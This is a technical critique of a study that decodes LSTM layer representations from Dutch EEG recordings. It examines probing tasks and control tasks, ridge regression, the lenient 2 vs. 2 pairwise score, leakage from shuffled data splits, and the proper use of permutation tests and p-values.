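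The Dutch tasks come from Linspector, a collection that *Universal and Independent* (2022) describes as 15 tasks in 24 languages.

The table shows accuracy in per cent. The guessing column gives the score Conneau and colleagues report for always giving the most common answer.

| Task | Label | Guessing | Embedding | Conv | LSTM1 | LSTM2 | LSTM3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense (English) | semantic | 50.0 | 43.2 | 53.2 | 63.2 | 70.7 | 63.9 |
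| Subject number (English) | semantic | 50.0 | 38.8 | 53.5 | 65.5 | 72.1 | 64.3 |
| Object number (English) | semantic | 50.0 | 39.5 | 52.1 | 66.8 | 71.7 | 65.8 |
| Coordination inversion (English) | semantic | 50.0 | 40.5 | 46.6 | 58.7 | 66.1 | 61.3 |
| Tense (Dutch) | semantic | – | 46.4 | 55.1 | 66.7 | 72.7 | 62.7 |
| Bigram shift (English) | syntactic | 50.0 | 43.1 | 53.1 | 70.8 | 69.4 | 58.0 |
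| Tree depth (English) | syntactic | 17.9 | 39.3 | 45.6 | 56.3 | 58.6 | 54.3 |
| Top constituent (English) | syntactic | 5.0 | 38.5 | 53.8 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 64.1 |
| Number (Dutch) | syntactic | – | 52.3 | 58.6 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 67.3 |
| Part of speech (Dutch) | syntactic | – | 39.6 | 53.7 | 69.8 | 76.1 | 60.3 |

Hashemzadeh and colleagues concluded that the evidence for syntax is strongest in LSTM1 and LSTM2, and the evidence for semantics in LSTM2. From this they predicted which layers should match the EEG in each condition.

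The table supports these claims for English but not for Dutch. In English, LSTM2 beats LSTM1 by 4.9 to 7.5 points on the semantic tasks, while the difference on the syntactic tasks ranges from 1.4 points in favour of LSTM1 to 2.3 in favour of LSTM2. In Dutch, LSTM2 gains 6.0 points on tense, the only semantic task, but also 6.3 on part of speech and 3.7 on number, which are both syntactic. The EEG decoder predicts vectors from the Dutch network, and for that network the probes show only that LSTM2 does better on every task.

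### Are the semantic tasks semantic?

The labels are also doubtful. Subject and object number count as semantic in English, but number counts as syntactic in Dutch, although all three tasks test the difference between singular and plural. Conneau and colleagues call the boundary between their syntactic and semantic tasks "somewhat arbitrary". They class tense and number as semantic, arguing that a model which treats words as unanalysed units has to rely on what the sentence denotes. That argument does not apply to a model that builds words from letters, because *-ed* and *-s* are part of its input.

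A probe can also solve these tasks without parsing the sentence, because in most sentences the verbs tend to share a tense and the nouns a number. Conneau and colleagues found that the main verb had the majority tense in 95.2% of their test sentences. The subject had the majority number in 75.9%, and the object in 78.7%. An average over all the words reflects the majority, even though it ignores word order. Averaging ordinary word vectors therefore gave 89.1% on tense, compared with 70.7% for LSTM2.

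Coordination inversion is more plausibly a test of meaning, since it often depends on how two statements relate, and LSTM2 beats LSTM1 on it by 7.4 points. But it is one task in one language. Conneau and colleagues' collection also has a task in which a noun or verb has been replaced with an implausible one, such as *ploy* with *spoonful*. Of the tasks in the collection, this comes closest to testing whether words make sense together, but the 2020 study doesn't report results for it.

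Averaging suits the Dutch tasks especially badly. Linspector tests single words, and *Multilingual Pretraining for Pixel Language Models* (2025) uses it for word-level probing. If each test item is one word, the network gets no context, and if it is a sentence, the average mixes the tested word's vector with those of its neighbours. Either way, the probe tests a different kind of vector from the one the EEG decoder has to predict, which represents one word in context.

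### Scores below guessing

All five English two-way tasks have equal numbers of each answer, so a classifier that learned nothing should score about 50%. The Embedding vector scores between 38.8% and 43.2%. Chance alone would almost never produce a score that low on a test set of 10,000 sentences, the size that Conneau and colleagues provide. The cause must be systematic, and the paper does not explain it.

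The classifier may have learned spelling cues from the training sentences that predicted the wrong labels in the test sentences. Similarly, Conneau and colleagues' simple word-count classifiers scored below chance on the implausible-word task, at 38% to 40% where guessing gives 50%. The 2020 study may also have used a smaller or unbalanced dataset, or a different score.

Other scores are odd too. Embedding gets about 40% on almost every English task, whether the task has two possible answers or twenty. On tree depth, LSTM2 scores 58.6%, higher than any translation-trained network in Conneau and colleagues' main results, but on tense it does far worse than a plain average of word vectors. Until someone reproduces the experiment, the table is safer for comparing layers within a task than for judging how much information any layer contains.

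The paper's summary figure has a related problem because it averages accuracy separately over the syntactic and semantic tasks, and the syntactic group includes tasks with guessing levels of 5% and 17.9%. An average of 40% is therefore well above guessing for the syntactic tasks but a failure for the semantic ones. Hashemzadeh and colleagues say that Embedding and Conv perform poorly on both kinds of task, yet Conv's 53.8% accuracy on top constituent is more than ten times the 5% guessing level.

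### What a control task would add

A good score can also come from the probe itself. A flexible classifier with enough training data may memorise which words go with which label and owe little to any grammatical information in the vector. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. In Dutch, *mannen* might always be a "verb" and *bouwen* always an "adjective". Since the labels follow no linguistic rule, a probe can learn them only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Their measure of a trustworthy probe is

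$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang tested probes for part of speech on ELMo, the LSTM-based network from Toneva and Wehbe's comparison. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, and adding another hidden layer did not help. Hashemzadeh and colleagues' probe also has two hidden layers, though with 100 units each instead of 1,000. Hewitt and Liang consider even a few hundred units too many. Cutting the units to ten per layer raised their two-layer probe's selectivity to 15.4 and left its accuracy almost unchanged.

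In their comparison, ELMo's lower layer gave slightly better part-of-speech accuracy than its upper layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), probably because a probe can identify individual words more easily from the layer closer to the input. If the same holds for the Dutch network, LSTM1's scores are more inflated than LSTM2's. LSTM2 might then lead on syntax as well, and LSTM1 would no longer be the syntactic layer.

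This is a conjecture, because Hashemzadeh and colleagues ran no control tasks. In the English tense and number tasks, memorising the target words cannot help directly, because Conneau and colleagues made sure that no target word appears in both the training and the test sentences. Hewitt and Liang's control would need changes to work here, since most of the English labels belong to whole sentences.

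Control tasks have since become common, though their results are not conclusive. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, presents selectivity as a baseline for reading probe accuracy, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds its part-of-speech control as Hewitt and Liang did. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task labels *love* as either a noun or a verb, never both, which is unlike real language and rewards pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that looked the least selective when measured with control tasks and the most selective by another measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to encode the labels given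 the vectors, which is smaller when the link between them is easy to learn.

A control based on position may suit the Dutch stimuli best. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes a language model's internal states along a chain of reasoning, where a state's position alone gives some information about the answer. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. In the main results, all 50 probes beat the shuffled control, so they must have used more than position.

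The Dutch sentences have the same weakness, because they all follow one sequence of word classes. A useful probe would be a linear classifier trained on the single-word vectors that the decoder has to predict, and compared with one trained on labels shuffled within each position. Part of speech could not be the label, because shuffling it within a position would change nothing. The label could instead be whether a noun is a diminutive, like *huisjes*, if enough items vary in that respect.

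## Fitting the decoder and scoring it on unseen data

A short stretch of EEG contains many more numbers than there are words in the Dutch study. A decoder can therefore match every word in its training data perfectly and still fail on new words. Most choices in fitting and scoring a decoder address this problem.

### From a recording to 12,800 numbers

The Dutch recordings contain 500 readings a second from each of 64 electrodes. Hashemzadeh and colleagues turned them into input for the decoder in three steps:

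1. They averaged the recordings of each item over all 27 listeners, separately for each electrode.
2. For each analysed word, they cut out the 400 milliseconds after the speaker began it, which gives 200 readings per electrode.
3. They joined the 200 readings from electrode 1 to the 200 from electrode 2, and so on, into one row of 64 × 200 = 12,800 numbers.

For *honden*, the row starts with the voltage at electrode 1 as the speaker begins the word and ends with the voltage at electrode 64 about 400 milliseconds later. A linear decoder can weight the reading at 150 milliseconds differently from the one at 300, but it ignores the order of the columns, so shuffling all 12,800 in the same way for every word would leave its predictions unchanged.

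The analysed words of one condition form a table $X$ with 640 rows, one per word, and 12,800 columns. The layer vectors for the same words form a table $Y$ with 640 rows and $P$ columns, where $P$ is the length of the layer vector. The decoder predicts each row of $Y$ from the matching row of $X$.

### What a group average can show

It is hard to tell why the single-listener decoders failed. Every listener may have a weak response that noise hides, or a few may have a strong response that the others lack. The average looks much the same in either case.

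The score also doesn't measure how well the decoder works on new listeners. The same 27 people contribute to every row of the training and test data, so only the test words are new to the decoder.

In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed three sets of brain recordings. They instead scored each participant separately, then tested whether the differences held across participants. But their data had more signal per person. In one fMRI dataset, for example, each value was an average over three repetitions of the same sentence.

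A compromise for the Dutch data would be to train the decoder on the average of 14 listeners and test it on different sentences, averaged over the other 13. This would show whether the link carries over to other people, but the averages would be noisier.

The loss from averaging matters less here than it would in a study of the brain. The aim is to find out what information the model's layers carry, and a group average can be used to measure that. It cannot support a claim that a typical listener's brain resembles the network.

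### The 400-millisecond window

The 2020 paper explains that the window is fixed because spoken words vary in length, and it mentions no other window length. In the thesis, Hashemzadeh reports that windows of 200 and 600 milliseconds were also tried and that 400 worked better for the LSTM vectors.

Choosing the best of three windows is a problem if the researchers compared them on the same words they later used for the reported scores, because the highest of three noisy scores tends to be too high. If all three windows were equally good and their scores varied independently around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest would exceed the true value by about 0.008 on average. The three LSTM layers scored 0.581, 0.600 and 0.569 in the Sentence condition, so an error of that size would matter.

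The real inflation is probably smaller, because the windows overlap and their scores are therefore correlated. The selection should also raise every layer's score somewhat, which affects the claim that a layer beats chance more than the ranking of the layers. Neither the paper nor the thesis gives the scores for the other windows, so readers can't check this.

The researchers could have avoided the problem by choosing the window using only the training data, as they did for the penalty. They could also have reported results for all three windows. Some later studies slide a short window along the response and report the score at each point in time.

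### Why ordinary regression fails

Hashemzadeh and colleagues used a linear decoder, which predicts each entry of the layer vector as a weighted sum of the 12,800 EEG numbers. If $x$ is the EEG row for one word, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = x\beta$$

where $\beta$ is a table of weights with 12,800 rows and $P$ columns. Ordinary regression chooses the weights that make the squared error on the training words as small as possible. With at most 640 words and 12,800 weights for each entry, infinitely many choices bring that error to zero.

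For example, suppose there is one training word with two EEG readings, (1, 1), and the number to predict is 2. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all give exactly 2, but for a new word with readings (1, 0), they predict 2, 0 and 1. The training data provide no basis for choosing among these predictions.

Software usually picks the smallest weights that fit exactly, here (1, 1). Hadidi and colleagues note that this solution can reproduce the training data perfectly, including its noise, and tends to be unstable. When they held out whole passages, sentences or stories, penalised regression predicted brain responses better than this solution did, whichever method they used to extract vectors from their main language model.

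Ridge regression, the method in the Dutch study, adds a penalty on large weights:

$$\min_{\beta}\; \lVert Y - X\beta \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2$$

The first term is the total squared error on the training words, and the second is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by a number $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ gives smaller weights. In the tiny case, ridge regression gives both readings the weight $2/(2+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 2$, the weights are (0.5, 0.5), and the decoder predicts 1 for the training word instead of the correct 2. The decoder fits the training data less closely, but its weights depend less on noise.

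The solution has a standard formula:

$$\hat{\beta} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula requires inverting a matrix of 12,800 by 12,800, about 164 million entries. A short piece of algebra avoids this. Multiplying out shows that

$$(X^\top X + \lambda I)\,X^\top = X^\top (X X^\top + \lambda I)$$

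since both sides equal $X^\top X X^\top + \lambda X^\top$. Multiplying by the two inverses then gives

$$\hat{\beta} = X^\top (X X^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} Y$$

The matrix to invert is now only 640 by 640, or smaller once some words are set aside for testing. The work of inverting a matrix grows roughly with the cube of its side, so this form needs about 1/8,000 of the computation at that step. This helps when the analysis has to repeat the fit thousands of times.

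The second form also makes it easier to see what the decoder does. Each entry of $XX^\top$ measures how similar the EEG responses to two training words are. For a new word with EEG row $x$, the prediction becomes

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i a_i\, y_i, \qquad a = x X^\top (X X^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

where $y_i$ is the layer vector of training word $i$. The decoder thus predicts a mixture of the layer vectors it has already seen, and the weights depend on how closely the new word's EEG resembles that of each training word. If the new word's EEG resembles a training word's for reasons that have nothing to do with language, that word's vector still enters the mixture.

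### Choosing the penalty

Hashemzadeh and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation within the training data, because choosing the $\lambda$ that scored best on the test words would make the test score too high, for the same reason as with the window. They split the training words into five parts, fitted the decoder on four of them with each candidate $\lambda$, and scored it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been held out once. The usual last step is to refit the decoder on all the training words with the best-scoring $\lambda$ before scoring it on the test words.

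They searched penalties between 0.1 and 200. Whether that range is wide enough depends on the scale of the EEG data, which the paper does not describe. Hadidi and colleagues rescaled every input column to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, using only the training data, and tried penalties of up to 524,288. If the Dutch EEG were on that scale, the diagonal entries of $XX^\top$ would average about 12,800, and a penalty of 200 would add less than 2% to them, which is mild for such noisy data. Reporting how often they selected 200 would show whether they needed to search higher.

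The researchers repeated the whole procedure for 200 random divisions of the data into training and test words, a method called Monte Carlo cross-validation. The thesis gives 500 divisions for what appear to be the same results. Neither the paper nor the thesis gives the share of words held out for testing in each division.

The score from a single division is noisy. If each division held out a fifth of the words, it would yield 128 test words, or 64 pairs. Guessing on 64 pairs gives an average score of 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, which is nearly as large as the smaller effects in the study. Averaging over 200 divisions removes most of the variation caused by how the words are split. But it adds no new sentences, so 500 divisions of the same 80 items are not much better evidence about Dutch than 200.

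### The 2 vs. 2 test

To score the decoder, Hashemzadeh and colleagues group the test words into pairs at random. Call the true layer vectors of a pair $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the predicted ones $\hat{y}_1$ and $\hat{y}_2$. The pair passes if

$$\cos(y_1, \hat{y}_1) + \cos(y_2, \hat{y}_2) > \cos(y_1, \hat{y}_2) + \cos(y_2, \hat{y}_1)$$

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at a right angle. The 2 vs. 2 accuracy is the share of pairs that pass.

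Suppose that the true vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The table shows the two sums for several pairs of predictions.

| Prediction for word 1 | Prediction for word 2 | Correct matching | Swapped matching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1.2 | pass |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.2 | 1.6 | fail |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 | 1.4 | tie |
| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.6 | 0.8 | pass |

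In the last row, the pair passes even though the prediction for word 2 is closer to word 1's true vector than to its own, because the prediction for word 1 is accurate enough to make up for it.

How ties are scored affects the chance level. Hashemzadeh and colleagues count a pass only if the first sum is greater, so a decoder that predicted the same vector for every word would score 0, although it is no worse than guessing. Exact ties are rare in practice, but counting them as half a pass is safer.

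If every vector is first scaled to length 1, the difference between the two sums simplifies to

$$(y_1 - y_2) \cdot (\hat{y}_1 - \hat{y}_2)$$

A pair therefore passes if the difference between the two predictions points even slightly in the direction of the true difference, whether or not either prediction is close to its true vector.

### How little a decoder needs to score well

This leniency has drawn criticism. Karamolegkou, Abdou and Søgaard (2023), in *Mapping Brains with Language Models*, surveyed more than 30 studies that link language models to fMRI or MEG. They imagine brain recordings that distinguish only long words from short ones, with equal numbers of each. Half of all pairs then contain one long and one short word, and the decoder gets all of these right. It guesses on the other half. The accuracy is

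$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$$

Scores in the studies they surveyed tend to lie between 0.7 and 0.8, so such a crude distinction could produce them.

The same calculation applies to the Dutch items, whose eight analysed words are two adjectives, four nouns and two verbs. Two randomly chosen words belong to the same class with a probability of about 0.375, so a decoder that recovered word class perfectly and nothing else would score about 0.81. The best score in the study is 0.600, which the decoder could reach by imperfectly distinguishing nouns from other words. Word class is a kind of syntactic information, so the result would still be meaningful, but word class is much simpler than the structure of a sentence.

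Karamolegkou and colleagues also cite Minnema and Herbelot (2019), who re-examined an earlier fMRI decoder with several scores and got positive results only on the pairwise one. A pairwise score above 0.5 is still evidence that some information passes from the recording to the prediction, but it doesn't show how much or what kind.

### Other ways to score the same predictions

Another way to score the decoder is to correlate the predicted and true values of each entry of the layer vector over all the test words, then average the correlations. The result can differ sharply from the 2 vs. 2 accuracy. For example, suppose a layer vector has 500 entries, and the decoder predicts one perfectly but always predicts the average for the other 499. If those 499 count as zero correlation, the mean correlation is 1/500, or 0.002. The 2 vs. 2 accuracy would be far above 0.5, because the two predictions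 in a pair differ only in the entry that the decoder gets right.

The correlation shows which entries the decoder can predict and weights them all equally, whereas the cosine gives more weight to entries with large values. Reporting both would show whether a layer's score comes from many entries or a few.

Squared error, which Hashemzadeh and colleagues report in an appendix, measures how far the predictions are from the true values. If the true vector is (1, 0), the prediction (0.5, 0) has a cosine of 1 but a squared error of 0.25. This matters for ridge regression because its penalty pulls predictions towards zero. Raw squared errors cannot be used to rank the layers, because equally good predictions have four times the error in a layer whose activations are twice as large.

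Dividing by a baseline solves this. Hadidi and colleagues use

$$R^2_{oos} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y}_{train})^2}$$

where $\bar{y}_{train}$ is the average in the training data. A score of 0 means that the model does no better than always predicting that average, and a negative score means that it does worse. They apply it to predictions of brain activity, but it would work equally well for the entries of a layer vector.

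Some scores compare each prediction with all the candidates instead of just one rival. *Cross-view Brain Decoding* (2022) ranks the true vectors by their correlation with the prediction and computes

$$1 - \frac{r-1}{n-1}$$

where $r$ is the rank of the correct vector among $n$. If 12 of 128 test words match a prediction better than the correct word does, the score for that prediction is still 0.91. Rank accuracy is thus about as lenient as pairwise accuracy, and in simulations by Karamolegkou and colleagues the two were almost interchangeable. Stricter still is to require the decoder to name the exact word. In *Brain2Word* (2020), which did this for fMRI, guessing gives only 0.06%.

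The 2 vs. 2 test is defensible because exact identification would probably be hopeless with the Dutch EEG, and a score on which every layer fails cannot rank the layers. *Semantic Alignment of EEG and Text* (2026), on decoding imagined speech, still calls the test standard and reports it alongside stricter scores, sampling pairs to balance the classes. The Dutch study would be easier to interpret if it had also reported a per-entry score.

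### Keeping the words of a sentence together

All these scores rely on the test words being new to the decoder. A test word may not be new if its neighbours are in the training set, because neighbouring words resemble each other in both tables.

EEG recordings made close together are similar whatever the listener hears, because electrodes drift and attention varies over seconds. This similarity is called temporal autocorrelation. Neighbouring windows can also contain the same readings. At the fastest word rate in Kaufeld and colleagues' recordings, a word lasts about 360 milliseconds, so a 400-millisecond window includes the first 40 milliseconds of the next word's window. Neighbouring words also tend to have similar layer vectors, because the LSTM computes each state from the previous one.

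Suppose *bouwen* is in the training set and *huisjes*, from the same sentence, is in the test set. The EEG for *huisjes* resembles that for *bouwen* partly because of drift, so the decoder gives *bouwen*'s layer vector a large weight in its mixture. That vector happens to resemble the correct one, and the decoder scores well without having learned any link between the brain's response to language and the layer.

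Splitting the data by sentence would fix this. For the Dutch study, that could mean holding out 16 items (128 words) and training on the other 64 items. The five parts used to choose the penalty would also need to be split by sentence, or the chosen penalty would tend to be too small.

The 2020 paper does not say whether the researchers did this. It refers to "held-out samples", and each sample is one word, which suggests but does not confirm a random split over words. If they held out a random fifth of the words, on average between five and six of the seven other analysed words in a test word's sentence would have been in the training set.

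### When the split reverses the ranking of layers

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, showed how much this can matter. They reanalysed three datasets from Schrimpf and colleagues' influential 2021 comparison of 43 models. Their encoding models predicted brain activity from the layers of GPT2-XL, a 48-layer transformer.

In the main fMRI dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences. A shuffled split assigns sentences to the training or test set at random, so sentences from one passage can end up in both. A contiguous split keeps each passage in one set. The early and late layers of GPT2-XL predicted brain activity best with shuffled splits, while the middle layers did best with contiguous splits. Across layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.929 in one experiment and −0.764 in the other, so the choice of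 split nearly reversed the ranking of layers.

The researchers then built a model that contains no linguistic information. It gives each sentence a list of numbers that resembles the lists of nearby sentences in the same passage and has nothing in common with those of other passages. For two passages of two sentences each, the lists could look like this:

| Sentence | List of numbers |
|---|---|
| passage 1, sentence 1 | (1, 0.6, 0, 0) |
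| passage 1, sentence 2 | (0.6, 1, 0, 0) |
| passage 2, sentence 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0.6) |
| passage 2, sentence 2 | (0, 0, 0.6, 1) |

If sentence 2 of passage 1 is in the test set and sentence 1 is in the training set, the model predicts a brain response similar to that for sentence 1. If the whole passage is in the test set, the first two columns are zero throughout the training data, so the model cannot learn anything from them.

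Under shuffled splits, this model predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL in both experiments. It accounted for 81.5% of the variance GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other. Under contiguous splits, it scored zero by construction.

The effect was weaker in the dataset most like the Dutch one. Five people with electrodes placed directly on the brain (electrocorticography, or ECoG) read 52 eight-word sentences one word at a time, for a total of 416 words, compared with 640 in each Dutch condition. Layer scores under the two kinds of split correlated at 0.622, so the layers mostly kept their ranking. Under shuffling, the model without language still performed 91.6% as well as GPT2-XL. Feghhi and colleagues suggest that ECoG is less autocorrelated than fMRI.

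The group extended the work in a 2025 preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, which became the 2026 paper by Hadidi and colleagues. They found that the pattern across layers reversed in the two fMRI datasets of the three they tested. The ECoG pattern again stayed broadly the same, but its peak moved from the later middle layers under shuffling to the earlier middle layers under contiguous splits. A shift of that size would matter to a study that distinguishes LSTM1 from LSTM2.

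Schrimpf and colleagues found that GPT2 transformers predicted brain activity better than recurrent networks did. With contiguous splits and the best way of extracting vectors for each model, Hadidi and colleagues found no consistent advantage for GPT2 over RWKV, a family of modern recurrent models. The link between how well a model predicts the next word and how well it predicts brain activity also disappeared among models that use context.

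Contiguous splits do not remove every confound. In the ECoG data, Feghhi and colleagues replaced GPT2-XL with nine numbers that encode only a word's position in its sentence. These predicted brain activity 90.8% as well as GPT2-XL, even with whole sentences held out, because position 3 in a test sentence resembles position 3 in a training sentence. It is unclear how to interpret this result, because brain activity in that dataset rises over the course of a sentence, possibly because the reader is building up its meaning, and the data cannot separate that process from position itself.

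### How far the warning applies to the Dutch study

The 2026 paper reviewed 28 encoding studies on other datasets and found only one that used shuffled splits. This is weak evidence that the Dutch study avoided shuffling, because most of those studies used long stories, where it is natural to hold out a contiguous block. The Dutch data are separate short items, as in the datasets where shuffling was common. Of the eight studies the paper found to have used shuffled splits on any dataset, only one clearly said so, which means a study that doesn't describe its split may still have shuffled.

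Averaging over 27 listeners reduces the noise, because drift that differs from person to person partly cancels out, but the remaining noise is no less autocorrelated. Averaging does not reduce slow responses that all listeners share, such as those to the melody of a sentence.

The study's results are mixed on whether a leak between neighbouring words raised the decoder's scores. A leak would help most on vectors that carry context forward, because the shared context makes neighbouring vectors similar. Consistent with this, the LSTM layers beat chance, while the Embedding and Conv vectors, which contain only the current word, did not. But the LSTM also carries its state forward through scrambled word lists, and the EEG recorded during them drifts as well, so a strong leak should have raised the Word-list scores too. No layer beat chance there. The window test is weaker evidence against a leak.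 Neighbouring words would share far more readings in 600-millisecond windows than in 400-millisecond ones, yet the longer windows did worse, although they also add 6,400 columns of mostly noise.

A leak probably does not explain the whole result, but it could have raised the LSTM layers' scores and changed the gaps between them, which are small. LSTM2 leads LSTM1 by 0.019 in the Sentence condition and by 0.008 in Jabberwocky (0.573 versus 0.565).

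Two reanalyses of the existing data would do much to settle this. One would hold out whole items, both for testing and for choosing the penalty. The other would keep the original split but give the decoder the list of numbers from the model without language instead of the EEG. Any accuracy above 0.5 in that second analysis would come from the resemblance between neighbouring layer vectors, and comparing it between layers would show which layers' accuracy rises most from a careless split.

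## Testing against chance and correcting for many tests

A decoder that guesses scores 0.5 on average on the 2 vs. 2 test, but a single study may get 0.47 or 0.54 by chance. LSTM2's score of 0.600 in the Sentence condition is therefore evidence of above-chance decoding only if guessing rarely produces a score that high with the same amount of data.

### How far guessing strays from 0.5

Schreiber and Krekelberg (2013), in *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging*, simulated fMRI recordings of pure noise. They labelled alternating blocks of time A and B, trained a classifier to distinguish them, and tested it on blocks it had not seen. Over 5,000 simulated experiments, the typical score was 50%, which is chance level. But scores of 60% to 70% were not unusual, and the spread depended on how much data each experiment had. No fixed cutoff can therefore separate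 real decoding from chance.

A common way to allow for luck is the binomial test, which treats every test pair as a coin flip and computes the probability of getting at least that many heads. If the Dutch study held out a fifth of its words each time, each random division of the data (a resample) had 64 test pairs, and the 200 resamples had 12,800. The share of heads in 12,800 fair flips has a standard deviation of

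$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{12{,}800}} \approx 0.0044$$

By this standard, even a score of 0.51 would be significant, with a p-value of about 0.01. The p-value is the probability of a score at least this high if the decoder is only guessing.

However, the pairs are not independent. All 64 pairs in a resample depend on the same decoder, so if noise in the training words improves it by chance, its accuracy rises on many pairs at once. Each word also appears in the test set about 40 times over the 200 resamples, always with the same recording and the same noise. The evidence in all 12,800 pairs comes from only 640 words.

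The Dutch results suggest that the binomial standard deviation is much too small. Hashemzadeh and colleagues also decoded a set of ordinary word vectors, which scored 0.55. This score is 11 binomial standard deviations above 0.5, but it was not significant in their own test. If chance scores were normally distributed, their standard deviation would have to be at least about 0.016, nearly four times the binomial value, for 0.55 to miss significance even at a threshold of p = 0.001.

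Schreiber and Krekelberg ran the binomial test on 1,000 noise-only datasets, of which a correct test at the 5% level should flag about 50 as significant. It flagged none when they tested each of 15 blocks once, but 16% when they tested each block ten times, with a different partner block each time, and counted all 150 results. A t-test on the separate test scores flagged more than 5% even without repeats, and the rate rose as they added repeats. Error bars based on the spread of those scores mislead in the same way.

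### The permutation test

A permutation test uses the study's own data to find out how guessing scores spread. For one layer and one condition, it has five steps:

1. Run the whole analysis on the real data and note the score.
2. Shuffle the rows of the table of layer vectors, so that the EEG response to *honden* may now go with the vector for *brengen*.
3. Run the whole analysis again on the shuffled data, including the choice of the ridge penalty, and note the score.
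4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a new shuffle each time, $B$ times in all. The $B$ scores form the null distribution.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, call this number $b$, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{B + 1}$$

If three of 1,000 shuffled scores are at least as high as the real score, p is 4/1,001, or about 0.004. The shuffled data contain the same recordings and layer vectors as the real data, and their resamples overlap just as much, so the overlap that invalidates the binomial test affects real and shuffled scores alike.

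This only works if step 3 matches step 1. If each shuffled score came from one resample while the real score averaged 200, the null distribution would have a standard deviation of about 0.06, and even a score of 0.600 would lie within two standard deviations of 0.5. Hashemzadeh and colleagues used more than 1,000 shuffles, training and testing the shuffled decoders as in the main analysis, but they do not give the number of resamples per shuffle. They presumably averaged over many, since a score as low as 0.553 was significant in one of their later analyses.

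With 1,000 shuffles and 200 resamples, the test requires 200,000 decoders for each layer in each condition, and several times more to choose the penalties. But a shuffle changes only the layer vectors, and the matrix inverted in ridge regression, $XX^\top + \lambda I$, contains only EEG data. If the researcher uses the same 200 resamples for every shuffle, they can compute each inverse once and reuse it for all the shuffles and all five vectors, which makes 10,000 shuffles practical.

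### Why p is never zero

The p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$, where $b$ is the number of the $B$ shuffled scores that reach the real one. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows why this formula is right. If there is no link between the EEG and the layer vectors, the real pairing is just another random pairing, so its score is equally likely to take any of the $B + 1$ places in the ranking. The probability that at most $b$ shuffled scores reach it is therefore $(b+1)/(B+1)$. The simpler formula $b/B$ gives zero whenever no shuffled score reaches the real one, which would mean that chance could never produce the result.

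They also derive this by calculus. Let $\pi$ be the unknown probability that a random shuffle scores at least as high as the real data. Without a link, $\pi$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Averaging the binomial probability of $b$ over all values of $\pi$ gives

$$\int_0^1 \binom{B}{b}\, \pi^b (1-\pi)^{B-b}\, d\pi = \frac{1}{B+1}$$

for every $b$ from 0 to $B$, so all the counts are equally likely. With 20 shuffles, a researcher who uses $b/B$ and a 5% level accepts both $b = 0$ and $b = 1$, and the true error rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. With 1,000 shuffles it is only 5.1%, which hardly matters for a single test.

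P-values of exactly zero are a serious problem when running many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of zero by chance, and they would remain significant under any correction.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact when the shuffles all differ from one another and from the original order. Random shuffles of 640 words almost certainly meet this condition, because the words have more than $10^{1500}$ possible orders.

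The smallest p-value a test can give is $1/(B+1)$:

| Shuffles | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 0.000999 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 |

P-values near this floor are also imprecise. If the true probability is 0.001, then on average one of 1,000 shuffles will score at least as high as the real data. But in 37% of cases none will, and in 26% two or more will, so repeating the shuffles on the same data could change the p-value from 0.001 to 0.003.

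### A shuffle tests only the link it breaks

Shuffling all 640 words breaks every link between the EEG and the layer vectors, including links through meaning, grammar, word length and position in the sentence. If the real score beats the shuffled ones, at least one link exists, but the test does not show which. To rule out a particular link as the explanation, a researcher needs a shuffle that preserves it. For position, this means exchanging vectors only between words at the same position in their sentences.

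An ordinary shuffle also breaks the similarity between neighbouring words. Phipson and Smyth point out that permutation tests assume independent observations, and neighbouring words are not independent.

Schreiber and Krekelberg showed that shuffling labels individually can produce too many false positives in data containing only noise. In their simulated recordings, a classifier that was right at one moment tended to be right at the next, so scores varied more with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. When they shuffled whole blocks of labels instead, the false positive rate was 5%, as intended.

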